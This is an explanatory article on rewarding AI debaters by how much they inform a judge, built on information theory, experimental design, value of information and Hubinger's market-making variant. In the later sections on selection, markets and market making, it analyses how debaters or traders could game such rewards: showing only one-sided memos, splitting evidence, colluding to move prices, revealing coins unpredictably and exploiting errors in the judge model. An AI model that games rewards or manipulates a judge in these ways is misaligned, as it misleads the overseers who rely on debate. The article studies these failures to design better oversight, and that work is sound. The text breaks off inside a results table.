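# Rewarding AI debaters for reducing the judge's uncertainty

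## AI debate, the judge's beliefs and how information is measured

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check by themselves. Two systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who is a person or a model standing in for one, and each debater's training reward depends on the judge's response. Debaters are normally rewarded for winning, but they could instead be rewarded for how much their contributions reduce the judge's uncertainty, change the judge's beliefs or improve the judge's decision. Few authors have explicitly proposed such a reward for debate. Most of the relevant theory comes from statistics, where researchers use it to choose experiments, and from economics, where they use it to value information.

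### The debate game of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate*, while at OpenAI. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The rewards are zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximise its probability of winning. After training, the debaters need only state their answers, because they have learned to choose them in anticipation of the debate. To save human time, the proposal also allows a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most of the training debates.

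Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration about Bali and Alaska, and if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she has in effect conceded.

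The method rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge limited to quick, polynomial-time checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP. By watching two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. Whether human judges can come close to this has to be tested, and Irving and colleagues say they are unsure whether argument can talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments.

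A human judge also needs instructions for picking the winner. The paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." This instruction is about information, but the reward depends only on the verdict. Suppose Bob wins the holiday debate with his point about expedited passports. Because Alice raised the problem, the judge now knows to apply for one, yet Alice gets no reward.

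The same loss of detail occurs in the paper's one reported experiment. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and had to commit to their digits in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The classifier rated all ten digits, but the rule for winning compared only the two under dispute. A debater would therefore have gained nothing by revealing a pixel that ruled out several of the other eight, even though it would have given the judge a good deal of information.

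However, Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. A debater could therefore win by making the judge less sure.

Later work on debate represents the judge's beliefs as probabilities. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds and updates it correctly on each revealed fact. Each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1, and their score is the opponent's distance from the judge's final belief minus their own. If the judge ends at 0.6 and the debaters answered 0.9 and 0.5, the debater who said 0.5 gains 0.2 and the other loses 0.2. This makes victory a matter of degree, but it still depends only on the judge's final belief, however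 little or much the debate did to form it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debates in which human judges stated their current beliefs between turns and gave probabilities, so that they could express low confidence when the arguments did not help. A reward for informing the judge would need probabilities like these.

### Credence, entropy and the log score

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. For a yes/no question, one number is enough, because a judge with credence 0.9 in "yes" has credence 0.1 in "no". The judge's credence before a contribution is called the prior, q, and the credence afterwards is called the posterior, p. If a question has more than two possible answers, the judge spreads credence over all of them, and the formulas below become sums over this list of answers, called the hypothesis set.

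Entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, measures how uncertain a set of credences is. For a yes/no question it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in units of bits. It is 0 when the judge is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at a credence of 0.5. At 0.9 it is 0.47 bits, and at 0.1 it is also 0.47 bits, because entropy depends on how lopsided the credences are and not on which answer they favour. The realised entropy drop from one contribution is H(q) − H(p). It is negative if the judge ends up less certain.

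The belief shift measures how far the judge has moved. Its formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The belief shift is zero if the judge's credence does not change and positive otherwise. A judge whose credence moves from 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy drop of zero but a belief shift of 2.5 bits.

Unlike either of those quantities, the log score depends on which answer is true. It is the logarithm of the credence the judge gave to the true answer, so a judge with credence p in yes scores log₂ p if the answer is yes and log₂(1 − p) if it is no. At p = 0.9, those scores are −0.15 and −3.32. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper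 if no other report does as well. The log score is proper because a judge who believes p and reports r has an expected score of p log₂ r + (1 − p) log₂(1 − r), which is highest at r = p. A rule that scores judges by the credence itself, rather than its logarithm, is not proper. Under that rule, a judge who believes 0.7 scores 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score and GJOpen uses the Brier score, another proper rule, based on squared error.

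Entropy and belief shift can both be expressed in terms of the log score. An honest judge's expected log score is −H(p), so entropy is the score that the judge expects to lose by not knowing the answer. The belief shift is how much better the judge expects the new credence to score than the old one, with the expectation taken under the posterior.

### Why three averages agree

Nobody knows which way an argument or an experiment will move the judge until it is complete. Its expected information gain is the average drop in the entropy of the judge's beliefs, taken over everything the judge thinks might be learned. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) introduced this measure for comparing experiments, and it remains the usual objective in Bayesian experimental design.

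Suppose a judge has credence 0.9 in a claim and can order a check that false claims always fail and true claims pass eight times in nine. The judge therefore expects a pass with probability 0.8 and a fail with probability 0.2. After a pass, the judge is certain the claim is true. A fail is equally likely to come from a true claim or a false one, so after a fail the judge's credence falls to 0.5.

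| Result of the check | Probability, by the judge's prediction | Posterior | Entropy drop (bits) | Belief shift (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.47 | +0.15 |
| Fail | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.53 | +0.74 |
| Average | | 0.9 | +0.27 | +0.27 |

The two averages are the same although the rows disagree about which result is worth more. The reason is short. For any single result, subtracting the entropy drop from the belief shift leaves

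(q − p) log₂(q/(1 − q))

The logarithm depends only on the prior, so it is the same for every result. The factor q − p varies with the result, but it averages to zero because the posteriors of a judge who updates by Bayes' rule must average to the prior. If the judge expected the check to raise the credence on average, the credence should already be higher.

Mutual information is a third route to 0.27. It measures how strongly two unknowns depend on each other, by comparing the probability of each combination of answer x and result y with what that probability would be if the two were unrelated:

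I = Σ P(x, y) log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

Only three combinations are possible here. A true claim that passes contributes 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.72), a true claim that fails contributes 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.18), and a false claim that fails contributes 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.02). The sum is 0.27. Each logarithm is the change in the judge's log score for that combination, so the expected gain in log score is also 0.27. In *Information and Inaccuracy*, Roche and Shogenji derive mutual information both as an average fall in uncertainty and as an average divergence. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) show in *Optimal experimental design* that the log score leads to the same criterion.

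Other measures of uncertainty behave the same way as entropy. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove that every measure of uncertainty that is concave, and zero when the answer is certain, has a matching measure of the information in a piece of news, such that the average information equals the average reduction in uncertainty. Kullback-Leibler divergence matches entropy, and squared distance between credences matches a variance-like measure. The equality fails if a measure from one pair is used with a measure from the other.

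The equality also depends on whose probabilities go into the average. Gureckis (2021), in *A Note About Negative Information*, distinguishes a "subjective" average, taken over the learner's own predictions, from an "empirical" average over what actually happens. Only the subjective average is guaranteed never to be negative. Suppose the judge in the example is overconfident, and only half of the claims they rate at 0.9 are true. The check then fails 56% of the time instead of 20%, and over many such claims the entropy drop averages −0.09 bits while the belief shift averages +0.48 bits. The two measures also differ when a judge is too easily persuaded, because if every fluent argument raises the judge's belief, the posteriors do not average out to the prior.

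### Paying for one argument at a time

A debater in training is rewarded for what it actually said, so the individual rows of the table matter as much as the bottom row. Suppose that in the holiday debate the judge gives Bali a probability of 0.9 before Alice mentions the passport and 0.5 afterwards. The entropy drop is 0.47 − 1 = −0.53 bits. The belief shift is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1), which is −0.42 + 1.16 = +0.74 bits. If the reward is the entropy drop, Alice loses about half a bit for a true and relevant objection and would have done better to say nothing, whereas the belief shift would give her a reward of 0.74 bits. Gureckis recounts Lindley's similar observation that a surprising result can leave an experimenter less sure than before, even though experiments are informative on average.

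Suppose Bob's reply about expedited passports then brings the judge back to 0.9. The reply scores +0.53 bits on either measure. Over the two turns, the entropy drops cancel out, while the belief shifts add up to 1.27 bits even though the judge's credence is back where it started. That may be fair, since the judge has learned about an obstacle and how to get round it, but two debaters who merely pushed a judge back and forth would get the same total.

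No adjustment of the formula removes this tension entirely. Frankel and Kamenica point out that if a measure is never negative, and is zero when beliefs do not change, its total over a particular sequence of news will in general depend on the order of the news, unless the measure is zero everywhere. The order can be made irrelevant on average, and they show why this is useful when a seller is paid for each piece of news. If the payment is the absolute difference between the buyer's old and new credences, a seller who reveals the whole truth at once to a buyer at 0.5 earns 0.5. If the seller first moves the buyer to 0.25 or 0.75 and reveals the rest later, the expected total rises to 0.625. Under Kullback-Leibler divergence the expected total is 1 bit either way, so the seller gains nothing by delaying.

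An experimenter chooses which check to run but not its result, whereas a debater chooses the statement itself, often knowing how it will affect the judge. If a debater knows one true fact that would confirm the judge's opinion and another that would unsettle it, a reward for entropy drop gives it a reason to offer the first, while a reward for belief shift gives it a reason to offer the second. The two rewards are then equal on average only if the judge correctly anticipates this selection and discounts for it. One possible solution is to reward the debater for the question it raises instead of the result. In the worked example, it would receive 0.27 bits for proposing the check, whether the check passes or fails. This requires someone to supply the judge's predictions in advance.

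Alice's reward for mentioning the passport depends on the aim. If the aim is to lower uncertainty, she earns −0.53 bits for what she said, or the expected information gain from raising the matter. If the aim is better decisions, she earns whatever the judge gains by choosing differently because of her objection, and nothing if the judge would have booked the same trip anyway. A reward for gains confirmed by outcomes has to wait until someone establishes whether Bali was the right choice, which may never happen. Her objection lowered the judge's log score by 0.85 bits if Bali was right and raised it by 2.32 bits if Bali was wrong. If the reward is for winning, as in the 2018 game, she earns it only if the judge finally sides with her.

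## The case for rewarding the expected fall in uncertainty

Expected information gain has a longer history outside debate than the other rewards Alice might earn for her passport objection. The argument for rewarding debaters for it starts from statisticians' argument for using it to choose experiments.

### Lindley's argument

A drug company deciding whether to launch a product can compare possible trials by the money it stands to make or lose. Many experiments don't inform such a decision, and Lindley wanted a way to compare those whose purpose is "to gain knowledge about the world".

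Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* sets out the reasoning for astronomers who must choose what to observe next. They cannot know what an observation will show, so they must predict it from their current beliefs. They work out how likely each result would be under each hypothesis, then average these probabilities, weighted by their credence in each hypothesis. Decision theory recommends the observation with the highest average utility over the predicted results. Lindley used the negative entropy of the astronomer's beliefs after the observation as the utility. If some observations take more resources than others, the astronomer can subtract a term for this from the utility.

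This rule rewards becoming sure that a star has a planet as much as becoming sure that it has none. It also gives no reward for an experiment whose outcome we can already predict exactly. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody needs to run such an experiment.

The choice of entropy is open to dispute. In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) finds no universal agreement on what counts as a measure of information. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argues that choosing a measure means choosing the payoffs in some decision problem. Even so, Rainforth and colleagues report that expected information gain typically performs best.

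### The computation

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a manufacturer knew of a defect in its product, and the judge's credence that it knew is 0.5. One debater proposes check X, an audit of the manufacturer's test records that gives the right answer 90% of the time. The other proposes check Y, a search of old emails for an admission. If the manufacturer knew, the search has a 19% chance of finding an admission. If it did not know, the search still has a 1% chance of finding a message that looks like an admission.

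1. List the hypotheses and the judge's credence in each. Here there are two, at 0.5 each, so the prior entropy is 1 bit.
2. Predict the findings. The audit is equally likely to report that the manufacturer knew or that it did not. The search succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1.
3. Predict the judge's posterior after each finding. For a judge who follows Bayes' rule, an admission raises the credence to 0.095/0.1 = 0.95, and an empty search lowers it to 0.405/0.9 = 0.45.
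4. Average the posterior entropies, weighting each by the chance of its finding, and subtract the result from the prior entropy.

| Check | Finding | Chance | Posterior | Posterior entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: audit | Manufacturer knew | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| X: audit | Manufacturer did not know | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Y: search | Admission found | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Y: search | Nothing found | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

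The average posterior entropy is 0.47 bits for the audit and 0.92 bits for the search. Their expected information gains are therefore 0.53 and 0.08 bits. The search could produce the most convincing single piece of evidence, but it will probably find nothing.

The same figures can be calculated from the findings instead of the hypotheses, as the entropy of the predicted findings minus the entropy that would remain in them if the judge knew the answer. For the audit, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. This version is convenient when a question has many possible answers but each check has few possible results.

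*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses the expected fall in uncertainty to choose questions for a language model that plays Twenty Questions without an opponent. In the paper's example, the model already knows that the mystery person is male and was born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European has an expected gain of 0.80 bits, because the remaining candidates split almost evenly and the answer for each is clear. Asking whether he was born in the 19th century has an expected gain of about zero. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal also has an expected gain of about zero. The answer is hard to predict, but it would be almost as hard to predict if the model knew who he was. A debater rewarded this way could therefore not earn much by raising questions that nobody can answer reliably.

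### What this would change in a debate

If debaters are rewarded for winning, the one arguing that the manufacturer knew has a reason to propose the audit only if it expects the result to support its claim. Rewarding expected information gain would instead give either debater 0.53 bits for proposing the audit, whatever the result, so even a debater assigned to the wrong side would have a reason to propose useful checks.

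The win reward also arrives only once, at the end, so the training algorithm has to work out which statements deserved it. Expected information gain gives a value for every turn. Rainforth and colleagues show that the expected gains from successive steps sum, on average, to the expected gain from the whole sequence. DeGroot proves a similar result for every measure of information that comes from a decision problem, and corrects earlier claims that only the entropy-based measure has this property.

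A debater earns nothing by repeating evidence to a judge who updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose such a judge's credence is 0.9 after the audit reports that the manufacturer knew. Reading the same report again has an expected gain of zero, because the judge can predict every word of it. A second audit by an independent team of equal reliability would have an expected gain of 0.21 bits, less than the first because the judge has less left to learn. Real people, however, may grow more confident when they hear the same claim three times, and a debater rewarded according to their reported credences would then gain from repeating it.

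Rewarding each turn separately discourages questions that only help later, a problem experimental designers know well. For example, asking who controlled the company's email archive doesn't reduce the judge's uncertainty about the defect, but it might lead to a much better search. A debater rewarded only for the immediate gain would skip the question. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a single questioning model by adding the gains from the next few turns to the reward for each question, with less weight on later turns.

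### What the estimate costs

With two hypotheses and two findings, the expected fall in uncertainty takes only a few lines of arithmetic to calculate. But an open-ended debate may have thousands of possible answers, and a finding may be a paragraph of text. The standard method is to simulate many findings and, for each one, run a second simulation over the hypotheses to estimate how probable that finding was, so the computation grows with the product of the two sample sizes. The convergence rates that Rainforth and colleagues give imply that halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Newer methods reduce this to four times, for instance by training a model once to approximate the second simulation, so that the computation for the two steps adds instead of multiplying. If a check has only a few possible results,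 the estimator can include all of them instead of sampling.

Kriz and colleagues keep the calculation small by using a fixed list of hypotheses that start out equally likely. A larger language model estimates how probable each answer would be under each hypothesis. This separates the reward from the beliefs of the model being trained, which would matter even more for debaters with an interest in the result.

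Kriz and colleagues also compare two ways of scoring a question. The realised score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the answer received under the true hypothesis, divided by the probability the questioner would have given it beforehand. The expected score averages this over all hypotheses and answers. If the questions come from the assumed model, both scores have the same average, but the expected score doesn't depend on which answer happens to come back. They found that the expected score trained their model better.

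A fixed list has its own drawback, because the reward covers only the hypotheses on it. If the list for the holiday debate contains only Bali and Alaska, a debater gets no reward for showing that Hawaii is better than both.

Using a language model's own beliefs avoids having to write a list of hypotheses, but Choudhury and colleagues found those beliefs unreliable. The models were overconfident in a handful of hypotheses. Even GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, often proposed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and did so more as the game went on. The implied probabilities also depended on whether the model generated the hypothesis or the answer first, so its credences were inconsistent. To address these problems, they ask the model for a varied batch of hypotheses, discard any that conflict with the history, and weight the rest equally.

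### When the model of the judge is wrong

The third step of the computation predicts how the judge will respond, so an error in that prediction makes the reward wrong. Suppose the judge distrusts auditors and would move only to 0.6 or 0.4 on hearing the audit's report. The expected fall in this judge's uncertainty is then 0.03 bits, but a training system that assumes a trusting judge would still give a reward of 0.53. A debater trained on that reward would learn to keep proposing audits. Such errors are likely if a model replaces a human judge in training, since people and models can respond to debate differently, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports.

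Experimental designers have the same problem. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, give the example of a doctor with two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition, but it gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong about 18% of the time in both directions. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, each test is expected to reduce the doctor's uncertainty by 0.31 bits. If the chance is really 40%, the expected reduction is 0.28 bits for test A and 0.30 for test B. At 60%, test A has the larger expected reduction.

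A cautious doctor would choose test B, because its value depends less on getting the prior right. Go and Isaac apply the same caution by scoring each experiment at roughly its lowest expected gain under any prior close to the stated one. The calculation reuses the samples from an ordinary estimate, so it adds little computation. However, it assumes that the doctor knows the tests' error rates.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, allow for mistakes about the error rates too. They warn that a wrong model can favour experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be. In their method, the experimenter plays against an imaginary opponent who may distort the model up to a fixed limit. The best response is to weaken all evidence by raising each likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule.

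With α = 0.5, an audit report that would have multiplied the judge's odds by nine multiplies them by three, so the credence rises from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.9. The robust value of the audit is 0.32 bits, down from 0.53, and the robust value of the email search is 0.04 bits, down from 0.08. At α = 1 the method gives the ordinary expected gain, and as α approaches 0 the value of every experiment falls to zero. Someone therefore has to choose α in advance, based on how far they trust the model.

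Both methods are designed for experiments, where nothing is searching for the model's mistakes. In debate training, the debater gains most from proposals whose effect the model overestimates, so training will tend to find them, and protection against small errors may not be enough.

### Letting a market judge the speakers

For human speakers, a betting market could replace the model of the judge, provided that events will later settle the question. An audience trades on the answer while one person speaks at a time, and the market price serves as the audience's shared credence. Speakers bid for each time slot. The highest bidder speaks, and the organiser pays that speaker in proportion to the information added to the prices during that slot.

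The payment depends on how prices actually move, so speakers have to base their bids on how they expect prices to move. A winning bid is therefore an estimate of expected information gain from someone who loses money if it is too high. The audience also has a reason to listen, because the auction has selected the speaker with the most to add.

Listeners take time to see what a point implies, so the stretches of speaking time have to be fairly long. News from elsewhere can also move the prices while someone is speaking. In a contest that gives two speakers equal time, this could give one of them an undeserved win. This is less of a problem in an auction, because speakers will bid more for a stretch in which they expect news.

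A more serious worry is that traders care about what other traders will do as well as about the evidence. A speaker with everyone's attention gives them something to coordinate on, so an emotional attack on the current price might earn as much as a good argument. If the organiser pays for any movement, two speakers could even agree to push the price in opposite directions and both collect. Paying for the fall in entropy defeats the simplest version of this scheme, because one speaker's gain and the other's loss cancel out. A stricter rule would pay only for moves that turn out to be in the right direction, but the speakers would have to wait for the outcome.

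### Choosing a question instead of an argument

Lindley's average over possible findings applies to a telescope observation, where nobody chooses the result. A debater who has already read the evidence chooses what the judge sees, so the average no longer describes what will happen.

Suppose the manufacturer's files contain ten memos, five suggesting that it knew of the defect and five suggesting that it did not. Each memo doubles the odds in the direction it supports. A judge who reads all ten ends at a probability of 0.5, where they started. A debater who shows only the five incriminating memos moves the judge to 0.97, an entropy drop of 0.80 bits, and an opponent who then produced the other five would lose 0.80 bits. Random selection would sometimes produce a lopsided sample too, but a judge who knew the selection was random could allow for that.

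The natural response is to reward the debater for its question instead. The debater proposes that the judge find out what the memos show as a whole, so it cannot raise its reward by picking memos. Language models that play Twenty Questions already work this way, since they choose the question and something else supplies the answer.

This reply has a drawback when the debater knows more than the judge. Suppose a debater has read the company's emails and knows that they contain an admission. The judge does not know this, so proposing the search still earns only 0.08 bits, and the debater does better to propose the audit for 0.53 bits. The judge then misses the best evidence in the case, even though the point of using expert debaters is that they know where to look. The debater could announce that the search will succeed, and a judge who believed it would raise the predicted chance of success.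 But the announcement is another argument that the debater chose for its effect, so the original problem returns.

Somebody also has to answer the question. An audit, a document search or a computer test can do this without relying on either debater. If only the opponent knows the answer, a reward for asking good questions gives the opponent no reason to answer truthfully. Proposals also need a limit or penalty, or a debater could collect rewards for endless inquiries that nobody carries out. Deducting the resources each check uses from the reward, as Loredo suggests for experiments, would discourage this. The case for the reward is therefore strongest when a question can be divided into checks that someone independent can run with few resources.

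### Whose belief takes the average

Scoring the question has another advantage, which a more general formula brings out. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, measure the information in a change of belief from q₀ to q₁ as

I = Σ r log₂(q₁/q₀)

where the sum runs over the hypothesis set and r is a third set of credences, which should be the best-justified view currently available. They prove that this is the only formula, apart from the choice of units, that meets four conditions. Information must be an average taken under r. It must add up across unrelated questions. An unchanged belief must contain no information. And a change that ends at r must never count as negative when r takes the average.

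If r is the judge's posterior, the formula gives the belief shift. If the right answer is known, all of r's weight is on that answer and the formula gives the change in log score. On this view, the realised entropy drop measures only a difference in uncertainty, not what someone learned from an observation. DeGroot argues similarly that an observation that leaves people less certain is still informative, because it suggests that their prior was misleading.

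Duersch and Catanach illustrate the difference with an image classifier that initially assigns probability 0.1 to each of the ten digits and, after processing a picture, assigns 0.952 to zero. The belief shift and the entropy drop are both 3.02 bits, whatever the picture shows. Their formula gives 3.25 bits if the picture is labeled zero. If it is labeled three, to which the classifier assigned only 0.001, the formula gives −7.11 bits, which strongly suggests that either the prediction or the label is wrong.

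The choice of r matters just as much in the manufacturer example. Suppose the audit reports that the manufacturer knew of the defect, and the judge's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Whose belief takes the average | Credence that the manufacturer knew | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, after the audit | 0.9 | +0.53 |
| The judge, before the audit | 0.5 | −0.74 |
| A sceptical expert | 0.2 | −1.69 |
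| Someone who knows that it knew | 1 | +0.85 |
| Someone who knows that it did not | 0 | −2.32 |

Only people whose own credence is above about 0.73 would consider the judge's move an improvement. If the judge's posterior is used as r, a persuasive debater helps set the standard that determines its own reward.

For any fixed r, the total over a debate depends only on the judge's first and last credences. Suppose a second audit contradicts the first and returns the judge's credence to 0.5. Measured by that final credence, the first audit contributed −0.74 bits and the second +0.74, for a total of zero. But the reward for the debater who proposed the first audit would fall from +0.53 to −0.74 bits because of a result that the debater could not have foreseen.

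Before the result of the first audit is known, the sceptical expert and the judge agree on what proposing the audit is worth, even though they will disagree about its result. If the manufacturer knew, the audit has a 90% chance of adding 0.85 bits and a 10% chance of subtracting 2.32, which averages to a gain of 0.53 bits. The average is the same if the manufacturer did not know. For the email search, the average gain is 0.05 bits if the manufacturer knew and 0.10 if it did not, so people with different credences value the search slightly differently, but nobody expects it to do harm. The average cannot be negative for any check, provided that the judge updates by Bayes' rule and everyone agrees on how likely each finding would be under each hypothesis. An expert who thinks the auditors are corrupt does not agree on those likelihoods, and could reasonably expect the audit to leave the judge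 worse informed.

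## The case for rewarding what helps the judge decide

The judge in the manufacturer case may have to act on the answer, for instance by ordering a recall or ruling for one side. A debater could earn a reward for how much its statements improve that decision. Economists call this improvement the value of information, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is one of the founding papers on it. A message that would not change what the judge does has zero value, however much the judge learns from it.

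### What a message is worth to a decision

DeGroot gives a formula for a single decision maker who sees the result of an experiment. Applied to a judge who reads a message, it is the expected payoff of the judge's new best choice minus the expected payoff of the choice the judge would have made without the message, both calculated using the judge's credences after the message. The difference is never negative, because no choice has a higher expected payoff under those credences than the new best choice.

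Suppose the judge must answer yes or no and earns one point for being right.

| Credence in yes | Judge's choice | Entropy drop (bits) | Belief shift (bits) | Value to the decision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Yes, then yes | +0.50 | +0.33 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes, then no | 0 | +0.03 | 0.10 |

The first message makes the judge much surer of a choice they had already made. The second leaves them exactly as uncertain as before but reverses their choice. By their own estimate, they now have a 55% chance of being right, and would have had a 45% chance if they had stuck with yes.

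The stakes matter as well as the choices. Suppose a needless recall loses 1 point and a missed defect loses 4. The judge should then order a recall whenever the credence in a defect is above 0.2. A move from 0.55 to 0.45 is now worth nothing, because the judge should order a recall either way. A move from 0.25 to 0.15 is worth 0.25 points, because at 0.15 the expected loss is 0.85 with a recall and 0.60 without one. The reward's designer therefore has to know what the judge will do with the answer and how bad each mistake would be.

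This kind of reward can also fail to credit evidence that matters only in combination. Suppose the judge is 95% sure that the manufacturer knew of the defect and, as in the first example, earns a point for the right answer. An audit that is right 90% of the time cannot change the judge's choice, because even a contrary report lowers the credence only to 0.68. The audit's value is therefore zero, although its expected information gain is 0.12 bits. Two independent contrary reports would lower the credence to 0.19 and reverse the choice, so the pair of audits is worth about 0.03 points on average. The debater who proposed the first audit earns nothing because all of that value is credited to the second, whereas rewarding expected information gain would have given credit for both.

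### Entropy as the loss in one particular decision

Information and usefulness are less distinct than these examples suggest. In a 1962 paper, DeGroot discussed how decision problems give rise to measures of uncertainty, and he later worked out three cases.

| The judge's task | Matching measure of uncertainty | What a message is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a number and lose the squared error | Variance | Squared change in the judge's average estimate |
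| State credences and earn the log score | Entropy | Belief shift |
| Pick one answer and earn a point if it is right | 1 minus the highest credence | Credence in the new favourite minus credence in the old one, both after the message |

Conversely, Frankel and Kamenica showed that every concave measure that is zero under certainty is the judge's loss from not having full knowledge in some decision problem. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, they define uncertainty as that loss: the payoff the judge would expect with full knowledge minus the best payoff available without it. A judge who is 60% sure of yes and earns a point for the right answer expects 1 point with full knowledge and 0.6 without, so the uncertainty is 0.4.

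A debater rewarded for the expected fall in the judge's entropy is therefore already helping the judge decide what credence to report when the log score sets the payoff. Every change in credence matters a little to that decision, so entropy is a reasonable default when nobody knows how people will use the answer. When the designers do know, entropy still rewards debaters for refining the judge's credence in ways that don't affect what people will choose.

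### Market making

Either reward can still go to an argument that impresses the judge at first but doesn't hold up. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed a variant of debate in which the reward depends on a prediction of the judge's final view. It uses two AI models, which we'll call the predictor and the trader. For a yes/no question, training works as follows.

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the judge's final credence in yes.
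2. The trader writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops moving.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a credence.
5. The predictor earns more the closer each of its predictions came to that credence. The trader earns more the further each argument moved the prediction.

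The developers then discard the trader and keep the predictor to answer questions. The name comes from an analogy with someone who can bet on a market and then influence it. If a share that pays $1 if the answer is yes costs 10 cents, a trader can buy ten shares for $1 and publish an argument that raises the price to 40 cents, making the shares worth $4.

A good predictor anticipates rebuttals, so an argument that the judge will later reject hardly moves the prediction. Hubinger hopes that the final prediction will match what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument, including arguments for positions that neither debater in a two-sided debate would have taken. The reward still depends on how far the credence moves, not on what the judge does with it. A trader earns three times as much for moving the prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 as for moving it from 0.55 to 0.45, even though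 only the second move crosses 0.5.

The idea resembles Katja Grace's older proposal, in "How to buy a truth from a liar", to pay an untrustworthy expert whenever their evidence changes your mind. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, concluded that this would fail because the expert could collect more by splitting the evidence into tiny pieces, as Frankel and Kamenica's seller did. To avoid this problem, Hubinger requires a myopic trader, one that optimizes only for the reward for its current argument and so has no incentive to hold anything back. He proposes to check that the trader is myopic with tools that inspect the model's internals.

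Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, still doubted that training would settle on the truth. Suppose the question is how many coins in a set landed heads. The judge sees only the coins the trader reveals and counts each hidden coin as half a head. If the trader always revealed every coin, the predictor would give the right total from the start and the trader would earn nothing. The trader does better by revealing coins unpredictably, so the predictor cannot anticipate the judge's answer. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic trader would take the predictor's current prediction as given and would not reason about how its own habits had shaped that prediction. Shah asked how anyone would train such a trader, and Hubinger conceded that his proposed safeguards might not work.

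Shah also thinks the judge has to do more in market making than in debate. In a debate about the sum of a thousand numbers, the debaters can keep halving the list until they reach a pair they disagree about, which takes about ten steps. The judge only has to check that pair. In market making, the judge has to reach the total from the arguments alone. Hubinger suggested letting the trader cite the predictor's answers to smaller sums, but Shah pointed out that outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is smaller, and the citations could be circular.

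Another commenter asked what would have happened if someone in 1690 had used such a system to ask whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about that for centuries without settling it, so a judge who stopped after a fixed number of rounds might give an almost arbitrary answer. Hubinger would stop only when the prediction stops changing. He accepts that even then some false arguments may persuade people more than any true one.

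### Market making with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version on 16 language models from three families. One copy of a model gave a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. A second copy of the same model wrote one sentence to raise or lower that number as much as possible, and was told not to make anything up. The exchange ended once the last three numbers were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten judgments. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the last judgment with that of the first.

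| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.74 | +6.08 | +5.00 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (everyday reasoning) | +0.99 | +6.67 | +0.89 |
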